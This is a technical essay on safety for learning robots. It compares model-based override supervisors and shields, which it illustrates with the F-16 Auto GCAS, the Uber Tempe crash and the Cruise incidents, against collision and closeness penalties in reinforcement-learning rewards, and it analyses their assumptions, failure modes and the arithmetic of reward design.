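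Suppose the person in the corridor model is waiting at a door and has a 5% chance of stepping forward in each time step. At speed 2 and gap 5, the absolute shield prevents the robot from holding its speed, because it could end up at gap 2. In the probabilistic model, the robot has a 5% chance of ending up there and then a 95% chance of stopping in time, so the risk of harm is 0.25%. A shield with a threshold of 1% therefore lets the robot hold its speed.

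An agent can run a total risk of 34% under a 10% limit, as in the four-step example by Könighofer and colleagues, because of the minimum in the formula. The formula assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible after the current action, but the shield does not enforce this. At the next step, the shield recalculates the risk without counting the risk already taken, and it approves the same risky action again.

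Könighofer and colleagues discuss two alternatives. The first is to forbid the risky action altogether, which works in this example but in general can leave an agent with no permitted action even where safe policies exist. The second is to track the risk already taken and permit the action only once. Shields of this second kind respect the overall limit, but they tend to be conservative and are hard to compute. They also withhold an action because of an earlier risk that caused no harm. Könighofer and colleagues instead calculate the risk afresh each time, and acknowledge that a shielded agent may then exceed the limit. A designer who needs the limit to hold for the whole delivery therefore can't rely on the shield's threshold to enforce it.

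## What the override's guarantee depends on

The proof that a supervisor keeps the robot in its recoverable set is conditional. In the corridor it holds if

1. the designers specified the harm that matters;
2. the model covers every movement that the robot and the person can really make;
3. the sensors report the true state, or miss it by no more than a known margin;
4. the supervisor finishes its check and acts within the time the model allows;
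5. the fallback works as modelled and does no harm of its own;
6. the robot starts in a recoverable state.

Some of these assumptions enter the separation distance of 4.1 metres as numbers, so we can calculate the effect of getting one wrong. In each row of the table except the first, one assumption is false and the supervisor does not adjust for it. The supervisor brakes when its sensor shows the person 4.145 metres away.

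| What is really the case | Distance the robot needs | Robot's speed when it touches the person |
|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 4.1 m | standing still |
| The sensor shows the person half a metre too far away | 4.6 m | 0.3 m/s |
| The supervisor takes half a second longer to react | 5.7 m | 0.8 m/s |
| The person is a child running at 3 m/s | 6.5 m | 0.7 m/s |
| The floor is wet and the brakes work half as well | 7.7 m | 0.9 m/s |

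The override is still useful despite these errors, because a robot without one might hit the person at 1.5 metres per second. But the proof no longer applies, so the override's value depends on how often its assumptions fail and by how much.

### Harms and movements outside the model

A supervisor protects people only from the harms listed in its specification. The corridor rule forbids the robot to touch a person while it is moving. A robot obeys this rule even if it stops for a walker and blocks a fire door, or catches the tube of a patient's drip stand without touching the patient. The designers can add both hazards to the specification, but then the sensors have to recognise drip stands and the model has to include them.

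Even with the right hazards on the list, the model has to predict movement correctly. Krasowski and colleagues call a model *conformant* if it over-approximates both the randomness in the real system and the designers' uncertainty about it. The model can be much simpler than the real system, as long as it allows for everything that system can do. Their framework also assumes that the rules of the environment don't change over time. But brake pads wear down, so a model that was conformant when the robot left the factory may not be a year later.

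A wrong model does not always lead to harm. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*, paired a learning agent with a controller that plans ahead on an estimated model and treats the safety limits as fixed constraints. The system executes a weighted average of the two proposed actions,

$$a = \beta(s)\,a_{\text{safe}} + (1-\beta(s))\,a_{\text{learned}},$$

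where the weight $\beta$ starts close to 1 in every state and falls in states where the agent has learned to do better. In four simulated environments, the agent stayed safe during training even when the parameters of the estimated model were wrong by more than 60%.

This is an encouraging experimental result, but not a hard guarantee. The theorems of Tian and colleagues concern the reward. They limit how far the combined policy's expected reward can differ from the safe controller's, and show that the agent can still reach the best policy despite the weighting. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the safe controller loses its influence, and safety then depends on what the agent has learned. Unlike switching, averaging can also send the agent straight at the walker when one controller would pass on the left and the other on the right.

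### Sensors that fail together with the machine

The margins in the separation formula cover bounded measurement errors, but not a person whom the sensor misses altogether or who is still behind a door. Suppose someone steps out two metres ahead of a robot driving at 1.5 metres per second and walks towards it. Even if the robot brakes at once, it hits the person at about 1 metre per second. To keep the guarantee, the robot would have to slow to 0.77 metres per second by the time it was two metres from any open doorway, in case somebody came out.

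This premise is easier to satisfy for an override on the F-16 fighter. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If the aircraft is about to hit the ground, the system takes over from the pilot, rolls the wings level, pulls up at five times the force of gravity, and then returns control. Engineers designed these steps by hand, and they override a human pilot, so there is no learning agent. The ground also doesn't move, whereas the person's walking accounts for most of the distance that the delivery robot needs.

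Shapiro's *Point of Recovery*, an article in a U.S. Air Force magazine, lists three requirements for the system in order of priority. First, it must do no harm, meaning it may not exceed the limits of the aircraft or the pilot or endanger either. Second, it must not interfere with low flying, combat manoeuvres or close formation. Third, it must prevent collisions. This order makes more sense for an aircraft that often flies low on purpose, because an early override would make many missions impossible. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*, a page by one of the system's developers, explains that the automatic manoeuvre therefore starts only at the last instant, and that the pilot can override it.

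Shapiro reports 1,670 automatic recoveries in 103 test flights without a failure. If real emergencies resembled the tests, this would put the failure rate below about 1 in 550 with 95% confidence. Lockheed Martin now credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014, while the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both pilot counts exceed the ten lives that, according to Shapiro, the Air Force had expected the system to save over the remaining life of the F-16 fleet. The Air Force is still extending and upgrading the system, according to captions in the U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026). However, rescue counts leave out the crashes that the system did not prevent. The Air Force Research Laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98% of accidents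 in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground.

In a different kind of accident, in South Korea in May 2023, an F-16 lost part of its electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, as it was entering cloud, according to the *United States Air Force Accident Investigation Board Report*. The power loss invalidated the navigation data and the display that showed the pilot where the horizon was. It also disabled Auto GCAS and the button that lets a pilot start the same recovery by hand. The aircraft reported that Auto GCAS had failed but gave no warning that the horizon display was wrong. The pilot became disoriented and ejected 710 feet above the ground, and the aircraft crashed in a field.

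The investigator named the power loss and the clouds as the causes, and did not claim that a working Auto GCAS would have saved the aircraft. But one fault disabled both the pilot's instruments and the system meant to protect a disoriented pilot. A supervisor that shares a power supply or a sensor with the system it supervises can fail just when it is most needed. Suppose the agent and the supervisor each fail once in a thousand hours. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same hour about once in a million hours. If the two share a power supply that fails once in ten thousand hours, they fail together at least a hundred times as often.

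### A late alarm and a distracted human

In March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that the car first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. At 44 miles per hour, the car was then about 110 metres away and had plenty of room to stop.

The sensors had located her, but the car failed to brake because it did not predict where she was going. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the car's software classified her in turn as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software ignored her earlier positions when it predicted her path. It assumed that unknown objects stood still and that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane. None of these assumptions fitted a person walking across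 the road, so for more than four seconds the software predicted that she would stay out of the car's path.

The software had detected that a collision was imminent by 1.2 seconds before impact, but it then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had introduced this "action suppression" to keep false alarms in its developmental system from causing violent manoeuvres. The delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and look for another path, or the human operator time to take over.

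The software could brake at up to 7 m/s² and could change its braking by no more than 5 m/s² each second. Within these limits, a car at 45 miles per hour needs about 42 metres to stop, which it covers in 2.1 seconds at constant speed. Once the car was closer than that to the pedestrian, braking within the limits could not stop it in time. Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required exceeding these limits. Waiting a second could help only if the alarm was false, the danger passed by itself or the human acted, and otherwise it left the car less time to brake.

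If a collision was still unavoidable after that second, the car sounded a warning and slowed gradually instead of braking hard to make the impact less severe. It struck the woman at 39 miles per hour. Braking at 7 m/s² from the moment of the alarm would have reduced the impact speed to under 20 miles per hour, if the brakes had reached full force immediately.

The proof of the recoverable set covers only states in which a safe action exists, so it does not apply to such a case. A supervisor therefore needs a rule for states outside the set. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield is formally impossible to compute when no safe action exists, and they advise designers to lower the safety requirement if they can. For a car that can no longer avoid hitting a person, the obvious lower requirement is to do so as slowly as possible.

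In Tempe, the last fallback was a human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. According to the NTSB, Uber had earlier removed the second operator from its test cars, and rarely checked whether operators were paying attention, though it had the means to. The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, but Uber's design switched it off during automated driving. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* attributes this to possible interference between Volvo's radars and Uber's sensors.

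After the crash, Uber changed the software to consider an object's earlier positions and to brake automatically even when braking could only soften a collision. Cars of this type generally use trained networks to classify what their sensors detect, so learning may have contributed to the confusion about the bicycle. However, engineers had chosen the values for the delay and the braking limits.

### A fallback that added to the harm

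Stopping is a safe fallback for the delivery robot nearly everywhere. It is less clearly safe for a car, which may cause another collision if it stops in a traffic lane. Self-driving cars therefore often have a second fallback, pulling over to the side of the road.

In San Francisco in October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The driverless car braked hard, but hit her and stopped with her underneath. Its software misclassified the event as a side collision, so the car started to pull over, as programmed, and dragged her about 20 feet. In November, Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would remain stationary after such a crash.

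A supervisor might well have judged the first contact unavoidable, but the car could have avoided the second movement by staying where it was. Pulling over is safe only if nobody is in front of the wheels or under them, and the software did not have correct information about either. The car used trained networks to perceive the road, but it chose its fallback using rules that engineers had set for different types of collision.

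The same mistake is possible in the corridor. A designer who worries about blocked fire doors could program the robot to drive to the nearest wall after an emergency stop. If the robot stopped because somebody fell in front of it, driving to the wall could injure that person. The supervisor has to check each step of a fallback sequence against the current state, just as it checks the agent's actions. If it cannot determine what is in front of the robot, it should not start the drive to the wall.

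### False alarms, deadlock and the freezing robot

A designer can protect the guarantee by assuming the worst about everything, but the robot then does less work. Consider a supervisor that checks for danger ten times a second. If one check in ten thousand raises a false alarm, the robot brakes unnecessarily about every 17 minutes. The designer could require five alarms in a row before the robot brakes. That would remove nearly all false alarms if the errors were independent, but a reflection on a polished floor can easily last longer than five readings. The rule would also delay every justified stop by 0.4 seconds. The robot and the walker would come 1.24 metres closer in that time, so the robot would need 5.4 metres instead of 4.1. Uber's one-second delay also reduced false alarms by postponing justified braking, but Uber did not add the corresponding distance.

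Even with perfect sensors, a supervisor can stop the robot permanently. If a person stops within 32 centimetres of the robot, the separation rule does not allow it to move. If the person is waiting for the robot to pass, neither moves. This is called a *deadlock*, and it can also happen between two robots with the same rule. No one is harmed, so the proof still holds, but the robot does not deliver its parcel.

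In a crowd where somebody is always within half a metre, the rule constantly limits the robot to 0.1 metres per second. The problem grows when the robot plans several seconds ahead. In the 1.7 seconds it needs to stop, a person could walk 2.7 metres in any direction, which is more than the width of many corridors. If the planner avoids every place that anyone might reach, one person can block the whole corridor.

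When a robot's planner predicts each person's movements separately, it becomes less certain the further it looks ahead, until every path seems too dangerous and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Peter Trautman and Andreas Krause named this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot* (2010). They argued that more accurate predictions would not be enough. In a sufficiently dense crowd, even a planner with an exact prediction for each individual would find no free path, because it would not account for people stepping aside for one another. They proposed predicting the movements of the robot and the people together, assuming that all of them help to avoid collisions.

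Relying on people to step aside makes the robot much more useful, but it gives up the worst-case assumption that a hard guarantee needs, since someone looking at a phone may not move. A robot that never relies on cooperation, however, will get stuck in places that people walk through easily. A designer can combine the two approaches by having the planner rely on cooperation and a supervisor stop the robot if people don't cooperate. The supervisor will still impose its low speed limit in a crowd, however good the planner is.

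Könighofer and colleagues describe safety properties as requirements that something bad never happens. A robot that never leaves its charging station satisfies most of them. They note that such a property can include a deadline, such as requiring a drone to reach its target within 30 minutes. But if the model allows a person to stand in the corridor for an hour, no action can guarantee delivery within 30 minutes, so no shield with this requirement exists. The designer then has to assume that people eventually move, or accept a guarantee that covers harm but not delivery.

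### Wider models, model checks and passive safety

The most direct way to handle a doubtful model is to widen it to cover worse conditions. The supervisor can assume that any person might run at 3 metres per second and that the floor is always wet, which raises the separation distance to more than 12 metres. A robot whose sensors reach ten metres ahead could then never drive at full speed, and at four metres from a person it would have to slow to half a metre per second. Krasowski and colleagues recommend probabilistic methods where designers cannot firmly bound measurement errors, model errors or disturbances.

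Könighofer and colleagues make a similar point about sensors and actuators. These fail only rarely, but a model that ignores their failures is too optimistic, and one that assumes they always fail is too pessimistic to be useful. A probabilistic shield can use an estimated failure rate instead. Its guarantee then depends on that estimate and on whether different components fail independently.

Designers can also keep the narrow model and check at run time whether it still fits. The supervisor assumes that a person moves at most 16 centimetres between two readings. If the sensor shows that someone has moved 30 centimetres, the supervisor can switch to a more cautious model or stop the robot. Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer's *ModelPlex* method (2014) derives such checks from the verified model, so designers do not have to guess which deviations matter.

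How much such a check helps depends on when the deviation begins. If a child ten metres from the robot is already running, the check detects the error within one or two readings, while the gap is still about nine metres. The robot needs 6.5 metres, so it can stop in time. If the child walks to within five metres and then starts to run, the check also detects the error at once, but a robot at full speed is already too close. The check also has to tolerate noise, or it will produce false alarms of its own. If each position reading can be off by 10 centimetres, a person walking normally can seem to have moved 36 centimetres between two readings. Finally, the check can test only what the robot observes, and the robot learns about the wet floor when it brakes, which may be too late.

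A third approach is to guarantee less. The delivery robot has a top speed of 1.5 metres per second, and the model allows people to walk at 1.6, so in a long enough corridor a person can catch the robot even if it drives away at full speed. If no contact were ever allowed, every state would be dangerous and no shield would exist. *Passive safety*, the standard used in the corridor so far, requires only that the robot is standing still at the moment of any contact, which leaves a recoverable set large enough to be useful. Krasowski and colleagues cite proofs of such weaker guarantees for both mobile robots and self-driving cars. For cars, the usual version is legal safety, which requires that the car does not cause a collision by breaking traffic rules.

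Passive safety leaves other people to avoid the stopped robot. In the corridor, the robot stopped 28 centimetres from the walker. A person approaching at 1.6 metres per second covers that distance in less than a fifth of a second, too quickly to react, and walks into the robot. Roboticists therefore also use a stricter version, *passive friendly safety*, which requires the robot to stop early enough for the other person to stop too. Giving the walker one second to react would add 1.6 metres to the separation distance, bringing it to 5.7 metres. This version still assumes that a person with a second to react will notice the robot and stop.

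## How a safety term in the reward works

Unlike an override, a safety term needs no model of how the robot and the people around it can move, because the agent learns from experience which situations cost it points. According to Krasowski and colleagues, this is the main advantage of putting safety into the agent's objective, and it makes the approach promising where unsafe actions do little damage. The designer only has to decide how many points each kind of unsafe event costs:

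$$R = R_{\text{task}} - C\cdot \mathbf{1}_{\text{collision}} - k(d).$$

$R_{\text{task}}$ is the reward for the job itself, such as 100 points for the parcel. $C$ is the deduction for a collision, and the symbol after it is 1 if a collision happens and 0 otherwise. The closeness penalty $k(d)$ depends on the distance $d$ to the nearest person and is zero beyond some limit.

### The reward behind robots that move among people

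Chen, Liu and colleagues (2016), in *Decentralized Non-communicating Multiagent Collision Avoidance with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, devised a reward that later researchers copied almost unchanged. Their method, CADRL (short for collision avoidance with deep reinforcement learning), steers agents that cannot tell each other where they are going, such as a robot and a pedestrian. They first wrote the task as a constrained problem, which was to reach the goal in the least expected time on condition that the two bodies never overlap. For learning, they replaced the condition with deductions. In the form that later papers print, the reward for one step is

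$$R = \begin{cases} -0.25 & \text{if } d < 0 \text{ (collision)} \\ -0.1 + d/2 & \text{if } 0 \le d < 0.2 \\ 1 & \text{if the agent reaches its goal} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $d$ is the smallest gap in metres between the agent and its neighbour during the step. The closeness penalty is zero at 20 centimetres and grows to 0.1 at contact. (The 2016 paper prints $-0.1 - d/2$, which would make the penalty shrink as the agents came closer. This is probably a misprint.) The reward contains no deduction for lost time. Discounting does that job, because a goal reached later adds less to the sum.

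Chen and colleagues started the training with 500 paths from a conventional collision-avoidance method. Early on, two agents that had to pass each other in a test case kept more than 40 centimetres apart. As training continued, the gap shrank to about 20 centimetres, the edge of the penalised zone. In random tests with two agents, the smallest gap averaged 19.9 centimetres. The agents had learned to pass about as close as they could without being penalised, so setting the edge of the zone largely determines how close the robot will pass. With eight agents, the average fell to 17 centimetres, which is inside the zone.

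Even with these deductions, agents often drove straight towards their goals and left others to move aside, which let them arrive quickly without a collision. Chen and colleagues therefore subtracted another 0.1 whenever one agent reached its goal with less than a second's delay while the other was delayed by more than two seconds.

*Crowd-Robot Interaction* (2018), by a different Chen and Liu and their colleagues, used the same constants for a robot in a crowd. *Social Navigation with Human Empowerment driven Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) changed little except that it counts a gap of less than one centimetre as a collision. The closeness penalty is now standard. *Socially aware navigation for mobile robots* (2025), a survey, reports that every work it covers combines a penalty for collisions, a reward for arrival and a penalty for coming uncomfortably close to people.

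A recent example is *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026). Its robot gains 1 point for reaching the goal and loses 0.5 for hitting a person, but only 0.05 for hitting an object. Within 20 centimetres of a person, it loses $(0.2-d)\,\Delta t/2$ points per step, where $d$ is the gap in metres and $\Delta t$ is 0.25 seconds. At a gap of 10 centimetres, it loses 0.05 points per second. Smaller terms reward progress towards the goal and penalise fast turning.

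The robot in *Adaptive Social Force Window Planner with Reinforcement Learning* (2024) loses 400 points for a collision, 800 times as many as the 2026 robot. The effect of a deduction depends on the other rewards and on how likely a collision is, so the larger deduction does not make the robot proportionally more cautious.

### A penalty sets a price

Suppose the delivery robot can either pass close to the walker or take a wider path. Passing close saves four tenths of a second, which is worth 0.4 points at the robot's rate of 0.1 points per tenth of a second. It also carries a 0.2% risk of a collision, whereas the wider path carries none. If the robot drives on after a collision, so that the penalty $C$ is the only cost, passing close earns more on average as long as

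$$0.4 > 0.002\,C, \quad\text{that is,}\quad C < 200.$$

A robot with the best possible policy passes close if the penalty is 199 and keeps its distance if the penalty is 201. More generally, suppose a saving worth $B$ comes at once and a collision would follow $n$ steps later with probability $q$. The break-even penalty is then

$$C = \frac{B}{\gamma^{n} q}.$$

If the robot estimates the risk at 0.1% instead of 0.2%, the threshold doubles from 200 to 400. If the collision is 50 steps ahead and the discount factor is 0.99, discounting reduces the penalty to 61% of its full value, and the original threshold of 200 rises to about 331. Doubling the reward for speed also doubles the threshold.

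The designer therefore can't choose a penalty without knowing the risk, and the robot has to learn the risk from rare events. If the risk is 0.2% per pass, the robot has a 37% chance of completing 500 close passes without a collision. From those passes alone, it would estimate the risk at zero, and no collision penalty, however large, would make it take the wider path.

A closeness penalty avoids this problem. If the robot loses half a point every time it passes within a metre of someone, the penalty is larger than the 0.4 points it saves by passing that close. The robot can learn this from its first few close passes, even if it has never hit anybody.

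The same arithmetic shows how small the collision penalty is under the published constants. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.9 per second for a robot with a preferred speed of 1 metre per second. Reaching a goal in ten seconds is worth $0.9^{10} = 0.35$ points, and reaching it in nine seconds is worth 0.39. If a collision subtracts 0.25 points and ends the run, the robot gains on average by accepting an immediate collision risk of up to 6% to arrive one second sooner.

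The trained robot nevertheless did well. In one set of simulations, the researchers removed the closeness penalty, kept only the collision penalty of 0.25, and made the simulated people ignore the robot. One version of their method completed all 500 test runs. A small penalty leads to collisions only where a risky route saves enough time, and the simulated crowd apparently offered few such routes. Still, at 95% confidence, the failure rate could be as high as 0.6%, and a different building might offer more shortcuts.

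### Shaping that leaves the best policy unchanged

There is a well-known way to shape a reward without side effects. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied which additions to a reward leave the best policy as it was. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each step. In the notation of the lecture notes *Inverse RL*, the added term is

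$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. Over a run of $T$ steps, the potentials of all the intermediate states cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^{t}\big(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big) = \gamma^{T}\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the designer sets the potential of the final state to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. The policy doesn't affect the starting state, so the added terms change the total by the same amount for every policy and leave the best policy unchanged.

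In the corridor, the potential could be the distance to the walker in metres. Without discounting, a robot that closes in from ten metres to half a metre loses 9.5 points, then gets them back as it drives off on the other side. This term therefore adds the same total to a wide pass as to a close one, so if passing close was the best choice under the original reward, it still is.

Many learning algorithms keep a running estimate, called a Q-value, of the total reward that follows each action. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that an agent with potential-based shaping makes the same updates as an agent without it whose initial Q-values already include the potentials. The shaping can therefore speed up learning or slow it down, depending on how good those initial estimates are, but it doesn't change what the agent should ultimately learn.

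A closeness penalty has to work differently from potential-based shaping. The robot never gets the deducted points back, so a close pass loses more reward than a wide one, and the best policy can change. This can make an unsafe optimum safe, but it can also make a good policy worse. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* proves that, apart from rescaling the reward, potential-based shaping is the only addition that preserves the best policy in every environment. With any other addition, the designer has to check what the new best policy is.

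### When a penalty is large enough

In the example of the close pass, any penalty above 200 makes the robot take the wider path. More generally, Massiani, Heim and colleagues (2021) prove in *Safe Value Functions* that there is a finite penalty $C^*$ such that, for every larger penalty, an optimal policy that starts in the recoverable set never fails and earns as much reward as any safe policy can. This result is the strongest theoretical argument for penalties.

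The theorem makes four assumptions:

- the present state and action determine the next state, with no randomness;
- the reward for each step is bounded;
- once the system has left the recoverable set, failure follows within a fixed number of steps $T_f$, whatever the agent does;
- the agent follows an optimal policy.

An agent outside the recoverable set is certain to incur the penalty, and discounting cannot reduce the penalty's weight below $\gamma^{T_f}$. The reward the agent can collect before failing is limited, so a large enough penalty gives every unrecoverable state a lower value than any recoverable one. Leaving the set is then never the best choice. The penalty never applies to an agent that stays inside, so raising it further does not change which safe policy is best.

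The proof gives a sufficient size for the penalty:

$$C^* = \frac{1}{\gamma^{T_f}}\left[ R_U\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T_f+1}}{1-\gamma} + \frac{\Delta R}{\gamma} - V_{\min} \right].$$

Here $R_U$ is the highest reward per step in an unrecoverable state. $\Delta R$ is the largest immediate advantage of an action that leads out of the recoverable set over one that stays inside. $V_{\min}$ is the lowest expected total reward of a safe policy starting from any recoverable state.

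The factor $1/\gamma^{T_f}$ can make the penalty very large if the agent is short-sighted, meaning that its discount factor $\gamma$ is low. Once braking can no longer prevent a collision with a walker who keeps coming, contact follows within 1.7 seconds, or 17 steps. The factor is 1.2 for a discount factor of 0.99 and 6 for a discount factor of 0.9. If the agent could delay an inevitable failure for 50 steps, the factor would be 1.7 and 194, respectively. Massiani and colleagues conclude that it is better to penalise the earliest sign of a failure than its final stage.

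The penalty needed to keep an agent safe also depends on the rest of the reward. In one of their examples, a satellite has to avoid crashing or drifting out of radio range. When the reward was one point for holding the target position and zero otherwise, any penalty above zero was enough. A second version gave a point whenever the satellite was near the right height, even if it was moving too fast to recover, and needed a penalty of 111. A third version deducted points for high speed and for using the thruster, which made some safe states worth less than unsafe ones, and the required penalty rose to 136.

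The assumption that nothing is random matters most for robots among people. Massiani and colleagues expect the result to extend to uncertain systems in which the agent can avoid failure despite every possible disturbance. In the corridor, this requires a limit on how fast people can move, as an override does. Lederer, Noorani and colleagues point out in *Risk-Sensitive Safety Filters for Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Guarantees* that if random disturbances can be arbitrarily large, guaranteeing that a system stays in a safe region forever is generally impossible. If driving always carries some risk and standing still carries none, a large enough penalty makes the best policy safe, but that policy is to stand still.

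A penalty is also a poor way to allow a small amount of risk. Suppose the owner would accept the close pass on one delivery in ten. This is easier to express as a limit on risk than as a penalty. At a penalty of 199, the best policy always passes close, and at 201 it never does. At exactly 200, both choices earn the same reward, so the robot does equally well passing close on every delivery or on one in ten. Massiani and colleagues use a similar two-action example to prove the point, and conclude that penalties alone are ill-suited to tasks that allow some risk.

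The theorem also doesn't cover how many people the robot hits while it is still learning. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty is enough when a neural network represents the policy, as it does in nearly all the robots discussed here. They warn that an arbitrarily large penalty can lead to poor exploration. But they also cite a benchmark in which penalty methods found policies that satisfied the constraints and outperformed algorithms designed for constrained problems, including CPO.

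### How many crashes a published reward accepts

Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, examined how heavily published rewards penalize a crash. They reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars. For nine of the papers, they could estimate the total reward for a car that drives well but crashes halfway, one that stays parked and one that reaches its destination. The table shows four of the nine.

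| Task | Crash halfway | Stay parked | Reach destination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town driving in the CARLA simulator | 501 | 0 | 1,003 |
| Roundabout | 601.5 | −50 | 1,225 |
| Highway | 673.9 | 0 | 1,357.9 |
| Intersection | −10.1 | −1 | 0.8 |

Seven of the nine rewards, including the first three in the table, give a higher score to a drive that is certain to end in a crash than to leaving the car parked, although almost anyone would prefer to leave it parked. The CARLA reward pays one point per metre and deducts 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which the car earns back by moving 0.02 millimetres. The car that crashes also loses the points for the rest of the route, but by then it has earned about 500 points, while the parked car has earned none.

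One of the seven rewards comes from work on a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues note that real-world safety standards should not apply to it.

For the other two rewards, staying parked beats a certain crash, but driving may still be worth some risk. To find out how much, Knox and colleagues calculated the crash rate at which driving and staying parked earn the same on average. If a fraction $q$ of drives ends in a crash, this happens when

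$$G_{\text{parked}} = (1-q)\,G_{\text{success}} + q\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

For the intersection, the break-even crash probability $q$ satisfies $-1 = 0.8\,(1-q) - 10.1\,q$, which gives $q = 0.165$. Staying parked becomes the better choice once the car crashes on more than about one drive in six. On a 20-metre route, with about five complete drives for each one that ends halfway in a crash, the break-even rate is one crash every 0.11 kilometres. The other reward, from a study of driving through crowds, breaks even at one crash every 1.02 kilometres.

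Knox and colleagues compared these figures with police-reported collisions in the United States. They roughly estimated the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 and 17, and found that even under the strictest of the nine rewards, an agent would accept crashing about 2,000 times as often as those drivers do.

These figures describe the rewards, and a car trained on one of them may crash far less often than the figures suggest, because every reward gives more for reaching the destination than for crashing. The calculations also assume particular speeds and route lengths, and they omit discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. But these details cannot explain a gap of three orders of magnitude, so a designer cannot use these rewards to judge whether a car is safe enough to drive.

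The same check works for the delivery robot. If a delivery takes one minute, a successful run earns 100 − 60 = 40 points. A run that ends in a collision halfway earns −30 points minus the penalty, and staying at the charging station earns nothing. With a penalty of 200, enough to rule out the close pass, driving earns more on average than staying put if the robot hits someone on fewer than 15% of its deliveries. To keep the robot at the station unless it has fewer than one collision in 10,000 deliveries, the owner has to set the penalty to about 400,000.

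### Penalties that keep the robot at home

A penalty of 400,000 makes learning difficult at the start of training. A robot that hits someone on one simulated delivery in ten loses about 40,000 points per delivery on average, whereas a robot that stays at the station loses none. Staying there remains the better choice until the robot has fewer than one collision in 10,000 deliveries, which it can't achieve without practice.

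Knox and colleagues describe this problem, in which the algorithm correctly learns that its current policy is too dangerous and settles on not moving. The result looks like the freezing robot problem, where a planner finds no free path, but here the cause is the size of the collision penalty. With a penalty of 200, the same beginner would gain an average of 13 points per delivery and keep driving.

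One suggestion is to start with a policy that already drives reasonably well, as Chen and colleagues did when they began training CADRL with 500 ready-made paths. Another option is to start with a small collision penalty and raise it to its proper value as the robot improves. This is a sensible compromise in simulation, but in a real corridor the penalty would be lowest when the robot is most likely to hit someone.

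A trained robot can be too cautious as well. With a collision penalty of 400,000 points, a collision risk of one in 10,000 lowers the expected reward by 40 points, as much as a whole delivery earns. If the robot wrongly estimates that risk for every corridor with a person in it, it will not enter those corridors. Few training runs are long enough to reliably distinguish such a small risk from zero.

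### When distance stands in for danger

A closeness penalty gives the robot more frequent feedback than a collision penalty, but closeness is only a proxy for harm. In *Crowd-Robot Interaction*, Chen and colleagues point out that the nearest person does not always matter most to a robot, because speed and direction count too.

A safety term might deduct one point for every time step a delivery robot spends within a metre of a person. At ten steps a second, the robot loses ten points a second for standing still beside someone reading a notice, although nobody is in danger. If it drives at full speed towards a walker two metres away, it loses nothing at that moment, although it is already too close to stop in time.

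The penalty can even encourage the robot to speed past people. Suppose the person reading the notice stands close enough to the robot's route that two metres of the route lie within the penalised zone. At 1.5 metres per second, the robot crosses the zone in 1.3 seconds and loses about 13 points. If it slows to half a metre per second, as most people would want, it spends four seconds there and loses 40. The 2026 reward has the same flaw on a smaller scale, because it also penalises time spent close to a person, whatever the robot's speed.

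A better term would depend on speed. The reward function for driving through crowds, the strictest in the audit, does this for collisions by deducting $1000\,(v^2+0.5)$ points at a speed of $v$ metres per second. An impact at 1.5 metres per second loses the robot 2,750 points, and one at 0.5 metres per second loses it 750. For closeness, the designer could penalise the robot when its distance from a person falls below the separation distance $S(v)$ that a supervisor would use. The robot would then lose points for driving fast towards someone but not for standing beside them. This requires estimates of walking speed and braking, so the safety term would no longer work without a model.

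Knox and colleagues found stand-ins of this kind in at least 13 of the 19 papers. One reward function penalises lane changes, which discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Another rewards the car for staying far from other vehicles. Such measures usually accompany good driving, but an agent that maximises them may give up something more important. The researchers advise designers to reward outcomes, such as arriving without a collision, and to add any hints about how to achieve them separately, in a form that does not change the best policy.

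Rewarding outcomes doesn't help with any outcome the designer forgets. The robot's reward contains nothing about drip stands, so the robot will knock one over to save a tenth of a second. Krasowski and colleagues say that learning the reward from human feedback doesn't solve this either, because people find it hard to convey safety rules that are conditional or rarely apply. Even with a correct reward, an agent may learn to act safely but ignore its task.

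Designers find many of these errors by watching what the agent does. Knox and colleagues asked how the rewards in their sample were designed, and all eight teams that answered had adjusted theirs by trial and error until the trained car drove acceptably. Such adjustment removes the obvious faults, but only in the situations the designers tested. If nobody stood reading a notice during the tests, the designers would not discover that their robot speeds up to get past such a person.

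## Safety as a separate constraint, and what training leaves open

With a penalty in the reward, the designer chooses how heavily to penalise unsafe behaviour, and training determines how much of it the robot ends up doing. In constrained reinforcement learning, the designer instead sets a limit on unsafe behaviour, and the algorithm searches for the penalty that keeps the robot within it.
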